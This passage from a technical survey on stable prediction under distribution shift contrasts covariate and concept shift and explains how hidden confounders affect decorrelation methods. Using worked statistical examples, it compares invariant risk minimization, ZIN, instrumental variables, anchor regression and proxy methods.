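where ε′ has variance 2/3 and η′ has variance 1/2. The variances of S, Y and V are again 1, 2 and 3, and the covariances are again 1 between S and Y, 2 between Y and V, and 1 between S and V. Since all the variables are normal with mean zero, the joint distribution is identical to the one before.

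The two stories lead to opposite advice once a link changes. At test time, the link from Y to V reverses in the first story, while in the second the link from Y to S reverses, so S = −Y/2 + η′.

| Predictor | Error in training | Error at test if V is the effect | Error at test if S is the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| S/2 + V/2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2V/3 | 0.667 | 6 | 0.667 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

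No predictor based on S and V has an error below 2 under both stories. After the reversal, S and V have the same joint distribution under both, but the expected outcome is (S − V)/2 under the first and (V − S)/2 under the second. Moving a prediction from 0 towards one of these values moves it away from the other. Unlabelled test data would not help, because it has the same distribution under both stories.

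The minimal stable variable set is {S, V} under both stories, so it does not reveal which covariate to trust when a mechanism changes.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for data pooled from several environments without environment labels. The paper treats the direct causes of Y as the invariant features. Theorem 1 states that whenever the other features are associated with Y, the same pooled data can also be generated by a different causal process in which some of those features are causes of Y.

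Their example uses the digits 0 and 1 in red or green. In the pooled data, the label agrees with the shape 75% of the time and with the colour 85% of the time. In the first version, the label follows the shape, and the colour follows the label in 80% of samples in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, the label follows the colour, and the shape follows the label in 80% of samples in one environment and 70% in the other. At test, the feature that follows the label (colour in the first version, shape in the second) agrees with it only 10% of the time.

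| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, shape is the cause | Test accuracy, colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which emphasises samples that a biased model gets wrong | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which infers environments from a first model's errors | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method without environment labels does well in at most one version. Lin and colleagues did not include decorrelation, but its result can be worked out by taking shape and colour as the two covariates. A logistic regression with an intercept is correctly specified here, so under any weights it gives shape a coefficient of 2.20 and colour 3.47. It therefore predicts from colour whenever the two disagree, so its test accuracy would be 10% in the first version and 85% in the second.

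### What environments and side information add

Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training environment. For the normal example, it is enough to compare regression coefficients across environments. Suppose a second training environment has V = Y/2 + η. The regression on both covariates gives S/2 + V/2 in the first environment and 0.8S + 0.4V in the second, but the regression on S alone has a slope of 1 in both. This is evidence that S is the covariate to keep, and the second environment provides it only because V's link to Y differs there. If V had been the cause and the link to S had changed, the slope on V alone would have stayed at 2/3.

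When no environment labels exist, ZIN builds environments from side information Z, such as the time or place of each sample. It searches for the split on Z that makes the model's features look least stable, and trains the model to do well despite that split. Lin and colleagues give two conditions for ZIN to find the invariant features. Z must give no further information about Y once the invariant features are known, and for each spurious feature, some split on Z must change its relation to Y. Under their other assumptions, ZIN fails if either condition is not met.

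Lin and colleagues show that the first condition fails if the split into environments can depend on Y, on X and Y together, or on each sample's index. An analyst therefore can't obtain suitable environments by regrouping the same samples until some pattern looks unstable.

The conditions also fit their experiments. One task was to predict whether a person in a photograph is smiling, using data where smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. The worst accuracy across test environments was 47.6% with one extra attribute as Z, the same as for ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. In classifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better as Z than climate did (66.1% against 62.5%). Climate itself helps to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition.

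An analyst with one environment and no side information has to rely on knowledge of how the data arose. Timing is often the most useful guide, since a covariate recorded before the outcome occurred cannot be an effect of it. But leaving out every covariate that might be an effect of the outcome doubles the error in the normal example if the link to V never changes.

### Selecting samples on the outcome

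The way a dataset was collected can also make V informative, even when Y has no effect on V. Let r(x, y) be the probability that a sample with covariates x and outcome y enters the dataset. Among the selected samples,

P(y|x, selected) = r(x, y) P(y|x) / Σ_y′ r(x, y′) P(y′|x).

If r depends only on X, it cancels out of the distribution of Y given X, and selection causes pure covariate shift. If r depends only on Y, that distribution changes, but a V that added no information before still adds none, so the analyst would select the right covariates but learn the wrong function. If r depends on Y and V together, V becomes informative and becomes part of the minimal stable variable set.

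The 2018 experiments of Kuang and colleagues include the last kind. They keep a sample with probability r if V equals Y, and with probability 1 − r otherwise. Suppose V is a coin flip unrelated to anything else, and r = 0.75. Selection then multiplies the odds of Y = 1 by 3 when V is 1 and divides them by 3 when V is 0. Where the probability of Y = 1 given S alone is 0.5, it becomes 0.75 among selected samples with V = 1 and 0.25 among those with V = 0. In an environment with r = 0.25, these two probabilities are swapped.

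Kuang and colleagues say that this design violates their assumption, and present it as a hard case in which the method has no guarantee. The size of the violation depends on how noisy Y is, because selection cannot change an outcome that S determines. For most values of S in this simulation, Y differs from what S implies only if a normal noise term, N(0, 0.2), exceeds about 0.5 in the wrong direction. If 0.2 is the standard deviation, this happens in 0.6% of samples, and selection at r = 0.75 changes the probability that Y matches what S implies from 0.994 only to 0.998 or 0.982. If 0.2 is the variance, it happens in 13% of samples, and selection changes that probability from 0.868 to 0.952 or 0.687. Kuang and colleagues don't specify which it is, so good results in this simulation could mean that the method tolerates concept shift or that there was little of it.

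Another of their simulations selects samples based on whether V matches a function of S, and Y has no noise. This is pure covariate shift, which the theory covers. Xu and colleagues likewise select on the outcome function f(S) rather than on Y itself.

The advertising data from the messaging app WeChat involve selection on the outcome twice. In the first test, Kuang and colleagues again select data so that chosen covariates correlate with Y, which here is whether a user liked an advertisement. Only 13.8% of users did, so the covariates probably leave much of Y undetermined. For a user with that average probability, selecting on one unrelated covariate at r = 0.6, the rate used in training, changes the probability to 19% or 10%, depending on V.

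The second test trains on users in their twenties and predicts for older groups. The experiment reduces age, like other non-binary attributes, to above or below the mean, so any difference in taste between users aged 45 and 65 appears as concept shift unless other covariates explain it. The share of likes also varied between the groups, and the method was less stable than its competitors. It outperformed them after Kuang and colleagues resampled each group on the outcome to equalise that share. This resampling multiplies the odds of a like by the same factor for every user in a group. It removes the concept shift if the groups differed only in their overall rate of likes, with the same distribution of covariates among users who liked the advertisement and the same among those who didn't, but it creates concept shift if the rates differed because the groups had different covariates.

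### Splitting a loss of accuracy into two parts

To learn how common concept shift is, researchers need to separate its effect from that of covariate shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this for a fixed model when some labelled test data are available. They compare the model's errors on a shared distribution, which favours covariate values common in both datasets. If p and q are the training and test densities of X, the shared density is proportional to pq/(p + q). The change in error then has three parts:

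1. the change when the covariates move from the training distribution to the shared one, with the training outcomes;
2. the change when the outcomes switch from training to test, with the covariates held at the shared distribution;
3. the change when the covariates move from the shared distribution to the test one, with the test outcomes.

The first and third parts measure covariate shift, and the second measures concept shift. A classifier that distinguishes training inputs from test inputs provides the weights needed to approximate the shared distribution.

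In the running example, when the link between S and V reverses, the shared distribution gives all six combinations of S and V equal probability. For the unweighted line, the split is as follows:

| What changes at test | Total rise in error | Part 1 | Part 2, concept shift | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between S and V reverses | 0.586 | 0.293 | 0 | 0.293 |
| Outcome becomes S − S² | 2.322 | 0 | 2.322 | 0 |
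| Both | 1.275 | 0.293 | 1.506 | −0.524 |

The parts can have opposite signs, as the last row shows, so a small total does not mean little has changed. The split also describes one model's errors, so the second part can be zero when a concept shift raises the error for some inputs and lowers it for others.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the method with employment data. A model trained in West Virginia without data on education was 61% accurate in Maryland, and the split attributed much of the loss to concept shift. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so leaving education out of the covariates made a covariate shift look like concept shift. After the researchers added education and retrained the model in West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

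The same thing happens if an analyst drops a stable covariate because its weighted coefficient is zero. The remaining covariates then no longer have a fixed relation to Y, even if the full set does. Repeating the split with only the selected covariates in place of X can reveal this.

Reweighting does help when the change is in the covariates. Cai and colleagues trained another employment model on data with too many people aged 25 or under, and it was 69% accurate on the general population. Weighting the training data to match that population raised accuracy to 80%. This weighting used knowledge of the target population, which isn't available when decorrelating.

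### How common concept shift is

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this split to five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They examined 169 pairs of training and test populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, though their introduction gives the figure as 80%. Peng Cui, a co-author, also co-wrote the founding papers on decorrelation.

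| Task | Training → test | Loss of accuracy, percentage points | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
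| Income, resampled by age | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers designed the last case to produce a covariate shift. Among the natural shifts, only the one over time was mostly covariate shift. The 169 pairs come from a few sources and all involve large losses, so 87.2% is not the chance that an arbitrary new environment brings concept shift. Liu and colleagues compared demographic groups in widely used benchmark datasets. A model trained on the largest group performed nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model for that smallest group.

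They suggest that tables are prone to concept shift because tables omit relevant variables, whereas an image or a text usually contains most of what determines its label. In this respect images suit decorrelation better, although learned features can still mix stable and unstable information. The 2024 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, still found concept shift to be the most common type across 60,000 configurations of models and settings, and found that methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

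Experiments repeated at many sites also show that reweighting often isn't enough. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies at 65 sites from two large replication projects in psychology. For each pair of sites, they predicted the effect at one from the results at the other, using participants' age, gender, education and similar traits at both. Prediction intervals that corrected only for differences in those traits contained the actual result less often than they should have, even though the sites were trying to run the same experiment. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work programmes in which covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

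Jin and colleagues put both shifts on a common scale and found that the concept shift was often smaller than the covariate shift. An analyst who has unlabelled test data could therefore use the covariate shift to estimate roughly how large the concept shift might be. Jin and colleagues limit this to settings where many small, accidental differences separate the sites. It doesn't hold in general, since in the running example the outcome can change from S + S² to S − S² while the covariates don't change.

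### Tests that use labelled test samples

With a few dozen labelled test samples, an analyst can regress the residuals Y − m̂(X) on the covariates and look for a non-zero intercept or slope, where m̂ is a flexible model fitted to the training data. If E[Y|X] has not changed and m̂ is accurate, the residuals average zero at every value of X. The weighted line is unsuitable for this check because it is misspecified, so its residuals vary systematically with X even when E[Y|X] has not changed.

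When the outcome changes from S + S² to S − S², the residuals average −4/3, which is more than four standard errors from zero with noise of variance 1 and 20 labelled samples. In the normal example with V reversed, the residuals average zero overall, so checking their mean would miss the shift. But their slope on V is −1, with a standard error of about 0.12 for 20 samples. Repeating the test with S as the only covariate would show no change, which indicates that V is the covariate to drop. An 80% chance of detecting a mean shift of only one tenth of the residuals' standard deviation requires about 800 labelled samples.

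*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) gives a test that can detect any change in the distribution of Y given X, not only in its mean. The analyst pools equal numbers of labelled training and test samples and trains two classifiers to identify which dataset a sample came from, one using only X and the other using both X and Y. The test statistic is the first classifier's cross-entropy on held-out samples minus the second's. If only the covariates have shifted, Y doesn't help to identify the dataset once X is known, and the statistic is zero apart from estimation error.

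With ideal classifiers, the statistic in the running example is 0 when only the link between S and V reverses. When only the outcome rule changes, it is 0.462, which is log 2 times two thirds, the fraction of samples whose outcome differs. When both change, it falls to 0.217, even though the outcome rule changes by just as much. This is because X alone now identifies the dataset in 90% of cases, so Y adds less information. A low value is therefore inconclusive when the covariates differ a lot, and where they don't overlap, the test cannot detect any change in the outcome rule.

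A poor first classifier can create a false alarm, and a poor second one can hide a real shift. In Oda's experiments on 202 pairs of datasets, the statistic separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly. Tests that train a model on each dataset and then swap the models did worse, because a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs looked like concept shift. Most of these experiments used thousands of samples per dataset, so the statistic suits an analyst with more than a few dozen labels. For larger samples, Chen and Xia also provide estimates of both kinds of shift with finite-sample guarantees.

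An average can hide a change that affects only some people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for subgroups whose performance has dropped, using a minimum subgroup size and a minimum drop chosen by the analyst. Liu and colleagues fit one model to each of two populations and use a shallow decision tree to find where the models disagree. Their income models for California and Puerto Rico differed widely for college-educated people in business and education jobs, which suggests that new labels would be most useful for that group.

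All these tests need outcomes from the new environment. If there are none yet, the closest substitute is to run the tests between earlier years or existing sites. A change there is a reason to expect others, but finding none doesn't guarantee that the outcome will depend on the covariates in the same way in the next environment.

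## Checking that no cause of the outcome is unobserved

An unobserved cause of the outcome, U, can change how the outcome depends on the recorded covariates from one environment to another, as education did in the employment example. U is a hidden confounder if it is also associated with at least one recorded covariate.

The founding papers exclude hidden confounders by assumption. In 2018 Kuang and colleagues noted that if the noise in Y is correlated with V, V can be a useful predictor in one environment but not in the next. In 2020 Kuang and colleagues assumed that the data include every stable covariate and that the noise in Y is independent of X, so a model can be misspecified only by omitting functions of S, such as S₁S₂. The first assumption is stricter than necessary, because a missing cause that is unrelated to every covariate only adds noise.

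### How a missing cause produces concept shift

The expected outcome given the recorded covariates is an average over the values of U:

E[Y|X = x] = Σᵤ E[Y|x, u] P(u|x).

Even if E[Y|x, u] is the same everywhere, E[Y|x] changes when P(u|x) does. By Bayes' rule, P(u|x) is proportional to P(x|u)P(u), so it can change because some values of U become more common or because the covariates relate differently to U. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in demographics that affect both a diagnosis and an X-ray image. A classifier trained at one hospital to predict the diagnosis from the image can then fail at the other.

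For a worked example, let S, U, ε and η be independent standard normal variables, with

Y = S + U + ε and V = U + η.

For example, Y could be the severity of a patient's lung disease, where S is the patient's age, U is how much the patient smokes and V is how yellow the patient's fingers are. The hospital records all of these except smoking.

S and V are already independent, so the independence weights all equal 1 and decorrelation leaves the data unchanged. The best estimate of U from V is V/2, so the regression returns

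Ŷ = S + V/2.

The predictor's mean squared error is 1.5, of which 1 comes from ε and 0.5 from uncertainty about U. Among the recorded covariates, {S, V} is the minimal stable variable set, so the method has again found the set it targets.

If V = −U + η at test, the error rises to 3.5, while a predictor that uses only S has an error of 2 in both environments. Weakening the link does less harm than reversing it. If V = aU + η at test, the error is (1 − a/2)² + 1.25, which is below 2 when a is between 0.27 and 3.73, so V remains useful unless the link loses almost three quarters of its strength.

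Checking whether V or Y was recorded first does not help here, because V is not an effect of Y. A nurse may note yellow fingers (V) years before the disease (Y) develops.

Some covariate shifts are harmless even with a hidden confounder. If a new hospital selects patients only by their recorded age and finger colour, P(u|x) stays the same, so Assumption 1.1 of Xu and colleagues still holds. The assumption can fail if the way V arises changes, for example because a nearby dye works stains the fingers of non-smokers.

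### What decorrelation still recovers

The damage depends on which covariates U is associated with. In the table, Y is always S + U + ε, the sample is unlimited, and ζ is another standard normal variable.

| Hidden cause | Change at test | Fitted predictor | Error in training | Error at test | What is still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U independent of S and V | None | S | 2 | 2 | Covariates, slopes and intercept |
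| U independent of S and V | Mean of U rises from 0 to 1 | S | 2 | 3 | Covariates and slopes |
| V = U + η | V = −U + η | S + 0.5V | 1.5 | 3.5 | Slope on S |
| S = U + ζ | S = −U + ζ | 1.5S | 1.5 | 3.5 | Covariates |

If the mean of an independent U shifts, the analyst can easily correct the predictions by adding the average residual from some labelled test samples to each one. With 20 samples, this reduces the error from 3 to about 2.1. This works because U enters the outcome as a separate term, so the shift changes only the intercept. If Y = (1 + U)S + ε instead, a fall in the mean of U from 0 to −2 changes the slope on S from 1 to −1.

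When U is tied to S, decorrelation correctly drops V, but the slope on S combines the effect of S with that of U. A slope of 1 would have an error of 2 both before and after the link reverses.

When U is tied to V, keeping V can reduce the prediction error. Suppose the link V = U + η holds but the mean of U rises to 2, as it would in a town with more smokers. V rises too and partly corrects the prediction, so the error of S + V/2 is 2.5, compared with 6 for S alone. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, in which the hidden variable shifts and the true causal slope predicts worse than ordinary least squares at every size of shift.

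The slope on S is also wrong if V depends on both S and U. Let V = S + U + η, with S and U still independent. The regression on both covariates gives S/2 + V/2, with or without weights, because the linear model is correct. Regressing on S alone gives the correct slope of 1 without weights, but 1/2 with independence weights. Among patients with the same V, those with a higher S tend to have a lower U. The weights give V the same distribution at every value of S, so U falls as S rises in the weighted data, and decorrelation has created confounding that was absent from the original data.

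### Why balanced covariates do not rule it out

The usual checks on the weights use only the recorded covariates. In the smoking example, the correlation and distance covariance of S and V are zero, and the effective sample size equals the actual sample size. The same data could come from a model without U, in which V causes Y with a coefficient of 1/2 and the noise has variance 1.5. Under that model, the predictor S + V/2 would keep its error of 1.5 however V changed.

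Causal inference has the same problem with the assumption of unconfoundedness, which states that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes given the recorded covariates. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how this assumption fails in housing programmes for homeless people. Caseworkers learn things in conversation that they never log, and these affect both who gets housing and who would become homeless again. The standard method weights by the inverse of the probability of the decision given the records, which balances the recorded covariates, but the groups can still differ in the information that caseworkers didn't log.

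To read all the coefficients from decorrelation as causal effects, an analyst must assume unconfoundedness for each covariate. In the smoking example, patients with V = 2 and patients with V = −2 have the same distribution of S, but their average values of U are 1 and −1. Stable prediction needs only the weaker assumption that P(u|x) does not change. But a researcher can often justify unconfoundedness for a treatment by assigning it at random, and covariates such as age can't be assigned.

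### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how much confounding it would take to change a conclusion. Cornfield and colleagues introduced the idea in 1959. For a linear regression, the bias in the coefficient of V depends on two shares of variance:

|bias| = √(R²_Y · R²_V / (1 − R²_V)) · sd(Y given S and V) / sd(V given S).

U explains a share R²_V of the variance in V that remains after accounting for the other covariates, and a share R²_Y of the variance in Y that remains after accounting for all recorded covariates. In the smoking example, these shares are 1/2 and 1/3, and the two standard deviations are √1.5 and √2. The bias is therefore 0.5, which is V's entire coefficient. The formula gives only the size of the bias. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that the sign of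 the bias is unknown because U is unobserved.

Cinelli and Hazlett proposed two summaries in 2020, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes as a recommended standard addition to regression results. The robustness value is the smallest value that would produce a given bias if both shares equalled it. The extreme scenario assumes that U explains all the remaining variance in Y, and gives the share of V that U would then have to explain to produce that bias.

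| Covariate | Coefficient | Robustness value for a true coefficient of zero | Share needed in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 55% | 40% |
| V | 0.5 | 43% | 25% |

The values for S and V are fairly close, although the coefficient of S is entirely causal and that of V is entirely spurious, so the analysis does not identify which covariate to drop. The analyst can use it to judge how strong an unrecorded variable to look for.

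To judge whether such a variable is plausible, analysts often compare it with recorded ones. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) treats each recorded covariate as if it were missing and calculates how much confounding its absence would cause. This comparison can be falsely reassuring. In the smoking example, S explains none of the variance in V, so the comparison would suggest that a confounder as strong as U is unlikely. Analysts have to use the unweighted data, because the comparison is useless after decorrelation, when no covariate explains any linear variation in another. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) counts judging whether a harmful violation is plausible among the hardest parts of sensitivity analysis.

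Training can also use a bound on confounding. Edmonds and colleagues use a model by Tan (2006), which limits how far the true odds of a decision can be from the odds estimated from the records. Suppose someone's estimated chance of receiving no housing is 20%, which gives a weight of 5. If the true odds may be up to twice or half the estimated odds, the true chance is between 11% and 33%, and the weight is between 3 and 9. The method chooses the risk score that performs best under the worst weights in these ranges. The weights must also have the correct average and reproduce the covariate distribution of the whole population, which excludes many extreme combinations. In tests on partly simulated data, the method reduced calibration error by up to 28.9% compared with traditional methods.

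Those weights correct for past decisions. A method that Edmonds and colleagues attribute to Sahoo and colleagues (2026) fits prediction in a new environment more closely. It bounds how strongly a sample's chance of entering the dataset depends on its outcome.

### What other methods need

Some methods can handle hidden confounders, but they need data that decorrelation doesn't, and they allow different changes at test.

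| Method | Additional data | Changes allowed at test |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | Variables that affect the covariates, are independent of U and affect Y only through the covariates | Any change in how the covariates arise |
| Anchor regression | Several training environments, or an outside variable that shifts the data | Shifts in directions seen in training, up to a chosen size |
| Proxy methods | A noisy measurement of U, several environments, or both, plus unlabelled test data | Changes in how common each value of U is |

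Only instrumental variables fully protect against the reversed link in the smoking example. Anchor regression does not cover this kind of shift, and the proxy methods require V to relate to U the same way everywhere.

### Instruments

Suppose contact with a dye, Z, also stains fingers, so that V = U + Z + η, where Z is standard normal and independent of everything else. Ordinary least squares gives V a coefficient of 1/3. Using Z as an instrument gives V a coefficient of Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, V), which is zero because the dye does not affect the lungs. S is independent of U, so it can serve as its own instrument, and it keeps its slope of 1. The resulting predictor has an error of 2 however V changes.

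Weak instruments make the estimate very noisy. With n samples, the variance of V's estimated coefficient is 2/n, but it would be 200/n if the dye's effect on V were a tenth as large. The analyst also needs at least as many instruments as covariates, where a covariate that serves as its own instrument counts as one.

*Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses the inputs from one environment as instruments for the inputs from another. Its co-authors include Kuang and Xiong, who co-wrote the founding papers on decorrelation. The two sets of inputs are related because they show the same kinds of objects, but each environment has its own hidden factor, such as the lighting in a set of photographs. In a linear model, the instrumental estimate converges to the true coefficients, while the least-squares estimate does not.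 The argument requires the inputs from one environment to be independent of the hidden factor in the other, which is doubtful if the same photographer took both sets of photographs.

An instrument recovers the causal function f, which is the safest predictor if the link to U might disappear. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove that no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than f if the outcome is f(X) plus a term that depends on the hidden variables and noise, and at least one possible environment makes X independent of the hidden variables. They also construct models that agree on all the training data but differ in the scale of the hidden variable. When a new environment sets the covariate to a multiple of that variable, any slope other than the causal one can have an arbitrarily large error.

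### Anchor regression

Anchor regression is a compromise between least squares and instrumental variables. It splits the residual into the part that an outside variable A, the anchor, can predict and the rest, then multiplies the squared error of the predictable part by γ. Setting γ = 1 gives least squares, and letting γ grow without limit gives the instrumental estimate. Setting γ = 0 removes the influence of A from the data before fitting.

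In an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise,

where H is hidden and H and both noise terms are standard normal. At test, a fixed shift replaces A.

| Method | Slope on X | Error, shift of 0 | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A removed, γ = 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares, γ = 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
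| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variables | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal slope, 1, is the best of the four only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. Their Theorem 1 shows that anchor regression minimises the worst error over all shifts up to a size set by γ. Here that size is √γ, or about 2.2 for γ = 5. Unlike an instrument, the anchor may affect the hidden variable or the outcome directly. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that when it does, the data no longer determine the causal slope, but the protection against shifts remains. The analyst needs the anchor only in training.

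The guarantee covers only directions in which the training data shifted. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, assume that the outcome is linear in X with fixed coefficients, that the hidden confounding is also fixed, and that environments differ only by shifts added to the covariates. Under these assumptions, the training data determine the coefficients only along the directions of past shifts. If test shifts go in other directions, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve grows in proportion to the mean square of those shifts.

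In the smoking example, suppose the training hospitals differ in their patients' ages but not in finger colour. The analyst then can't tell from the data whether V has no effect on Y or an effect that the hidden confounding masks. If the analyst knows only that the vector of true coefficients has length at most 1.5, the coefficient on V could be anything from −1.12 to 1.12. For a test shift in V with a mean square of 4, the lowest possible worst-case error is 7, which a predictor that ignores V achieves. The worst-case error of S + V/2 is about 12. Decorrelation uses a single training environment, so there are no past shifts to learn from and the data determine none of the coefficients.

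Kostin and colleagues also tested this on gene-expression data, using three genes to predict a fourth in each of 28 problems. Anchor regression was among the best methods when the test data contained only the intervention seen in training, but it lost its advantage when some test samples came from interventions on other genes.

### Proxies for the hidden cause

A proxy is a noisy measurement of U. Suppose U is a condition that patients either have or don't have, and that it raises the outcome from 0 to 1. A test is positive for 80% of patients with the condition and 20% of those without it. Among patients with the same recorded covariates, the hospitals report:

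| Hospital | Positive tests | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32% | 0.2 |
| Second | 68% | 0.8 |
| New | 50% | unknown |

The first two hospitals determine a straight line, in which the average outcome is −1/3 plus 5/3 times the share of positive tests. For the new hospital, the line gives an average outcome of 0.5, which is correct because half of its patients have the condition. The analyst does not need to know who has the condition or how accurate the test is.

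The line is a simple case of what Tsai and colleagues call a bridge function, which converts the distribution of the proxy into an expected outcome. They assume that only the distribution of U changes between environments and that every value of U at test also occurs in training. If U has k values, the method needs at least k training environments and a proxy with at least k values, and these must differ enough to distinguish the values of U. If U is continuous, no finite number of environments is generally enough, although the method worked in their experiments with two environments. One environment can be enough if the data also contain a variable through which X affects Y, such as the features a doctor reads from an X-ray.

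The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2024) needs the proxy only in training. It first uses the proxy to learn the probability of each hidden class given X, then trains a separate predictor for each class. At test time, it uses unlabelled inputs to estimate how common each class has become and adjusts the class probabilities to match. For example, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of belonging to a class that made up 20% of the training data. If the class makes up 60% of the new population, the patient's chance rises to 86%.

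This method requires that, for each class, some inputs indicate it with probability at least η, where η is above 1/2. Theorem 1 bounds the error in the class probabilities by a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1). The ratio is 0.125 for η = 0.9 but 2 for η = 0.6, where the bound is likely to be useless. The paper also shows that η approaches 1 as the number of covariates grows, provided that each adds information about the class. Adding covariates therefore helps this method, although it makes independence weights harder to learn.

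Proxies often miss some differences in U. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of an expert who inspects drones but can't tell some manufacturers' quality levels apart. They group the values of U that the proxy cannot distinguish and prove that the data can still determine the best predictor if the training environments contain sufficiently different mixtures of these groups. They also assume that the groups capture the differences in U that matter for the outcome. The analyst cannot test this assumption directly.

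The simplest way to use a measurement of U is to add it to the covariates. If the hospital in the first example recorded smoking exactly, V's coefficient would be zero and the error would be 1 in both environments. Even an imprecise record helps. Suppose patients report W, which equals U plus independent noise of variance 1/4. The regression then gives

Ŷ = S + 0.667W + 0.167V.

Its error is 1.17 in training and 1.39 after the link between U and V reverses, compared with 1.5 and 3.5 without W.

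## What the experiments show

Researchers have tested decorrelation on simulated data, where they can make most of the conditions hold, and on real data, where none of the papers below verifies them. In simulations with enough samples, decorrelation keeps errors steady when the link between stable and unstable covariates reverses. With few samples or strongly correlated stable covariates, it often predicts worse than ordinary least squares, even on average across environments that include reversals.

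### How the simulations create new environments

Most of the simulations use the selection scheme described earlier, which favours samples whose unstable covariate V is close to the outcome function f(S). In 2020 Kuang and colleagues kept each sample with probability r^(−5D), where r is the selection strength and D is the distance between f(S) and V. When r is negative, D is the distance between f(S) and −V, which reverses the link between V and f(S).

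This is pure covariate shift. The data also include every cause of the outcome, which rules out hidden confounders, and every combination of covariate values has nonzero probability, which provides overlap in the population. The design doesn't guarantee usable weights or a large enough sample, so the simulations mainly test those two conditions.

Average scores depend on how many test environments reverse the link. Xu and colleagues use ten test environments, five of which reverse it. In the running example, Y = S + S², the weighted line has a lower average error than the unweighted one only if more than 23% of the test environments reverse the link completely. If reversals are rarer than in the simulations, weighting will probably help less, or not at all.

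### Picking out the stable covariates

Xu and colleagues trained on 10,000 samples with five stable and five unstable covariates, at seven selection strengths from 1.5 to 3. They compared ten ways of ranking the covariates, including least squares, the lasso, random forests and the two standard decorrelation methods, DWR (removes pairwise covariances) and SRDO (uses a classifier). They then trained a small neural network to predict Y from each method's five top-ranked covariates.

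The two decorrelation methods ranked the stable covariates highest overall, and the networks trained on the covariates they selected had the lowest and steadiest errors. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of covariates kept from SRDO's ranking, keeping five gave the best results. SRDO ranked every stable covariate above every unstable one in all eight settings they report, which combine four selection strengths with two kinds of outcome.

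These rankings also follow the sizes of the linear coefficients. The covariate with a coefficient of 1 always comes first, and the two with coefficients of 1/3 and −1/3 always come fourth and fifth. The experiment is therefore good evidence only that SRDO can detect linear effects despite a misleading V. It also gives every method the correct number of covariates to keep, which an analyst would have to estimate.

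DWR did well when the outcome was linear plus S₁S₂S₃/4. When a random neural network generated the non-linear part and selection was strong, DWR failed to find the stable covariates, and SRDO did much better. The product term is an easy case for linear decorrelation because its variance before selection is only about 2% of the variance of f(S), so removing covariances removes most of the dependence that matters.

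### Adding covariates

Kuang and colleagues tested DWR with a larger omitted term, S₁S₂S₃, and repeated the training 50 times in each setting. The table gives their results for 2,000 samples. The error on V is the sum of the absolute coefficients on all unstable covariates, and the stability error is the standard deviation of the prediction error across test environments.

| Covariates | Training r | Error on V, least squares | Error on V, DWR | Average error, least squares | Average error, DWR | Stability error, least squares | Stability error, DWR |
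|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.243 | 0.052 | 0.486 | 0.476 | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.332 | 0.077 | 0.514 | 0.473 | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.568 | 0.476 | 0.144 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.426 | 0.260 | 0.523 | 0.480 | 0.116 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 0.490 | 0.138 | 0.073 |

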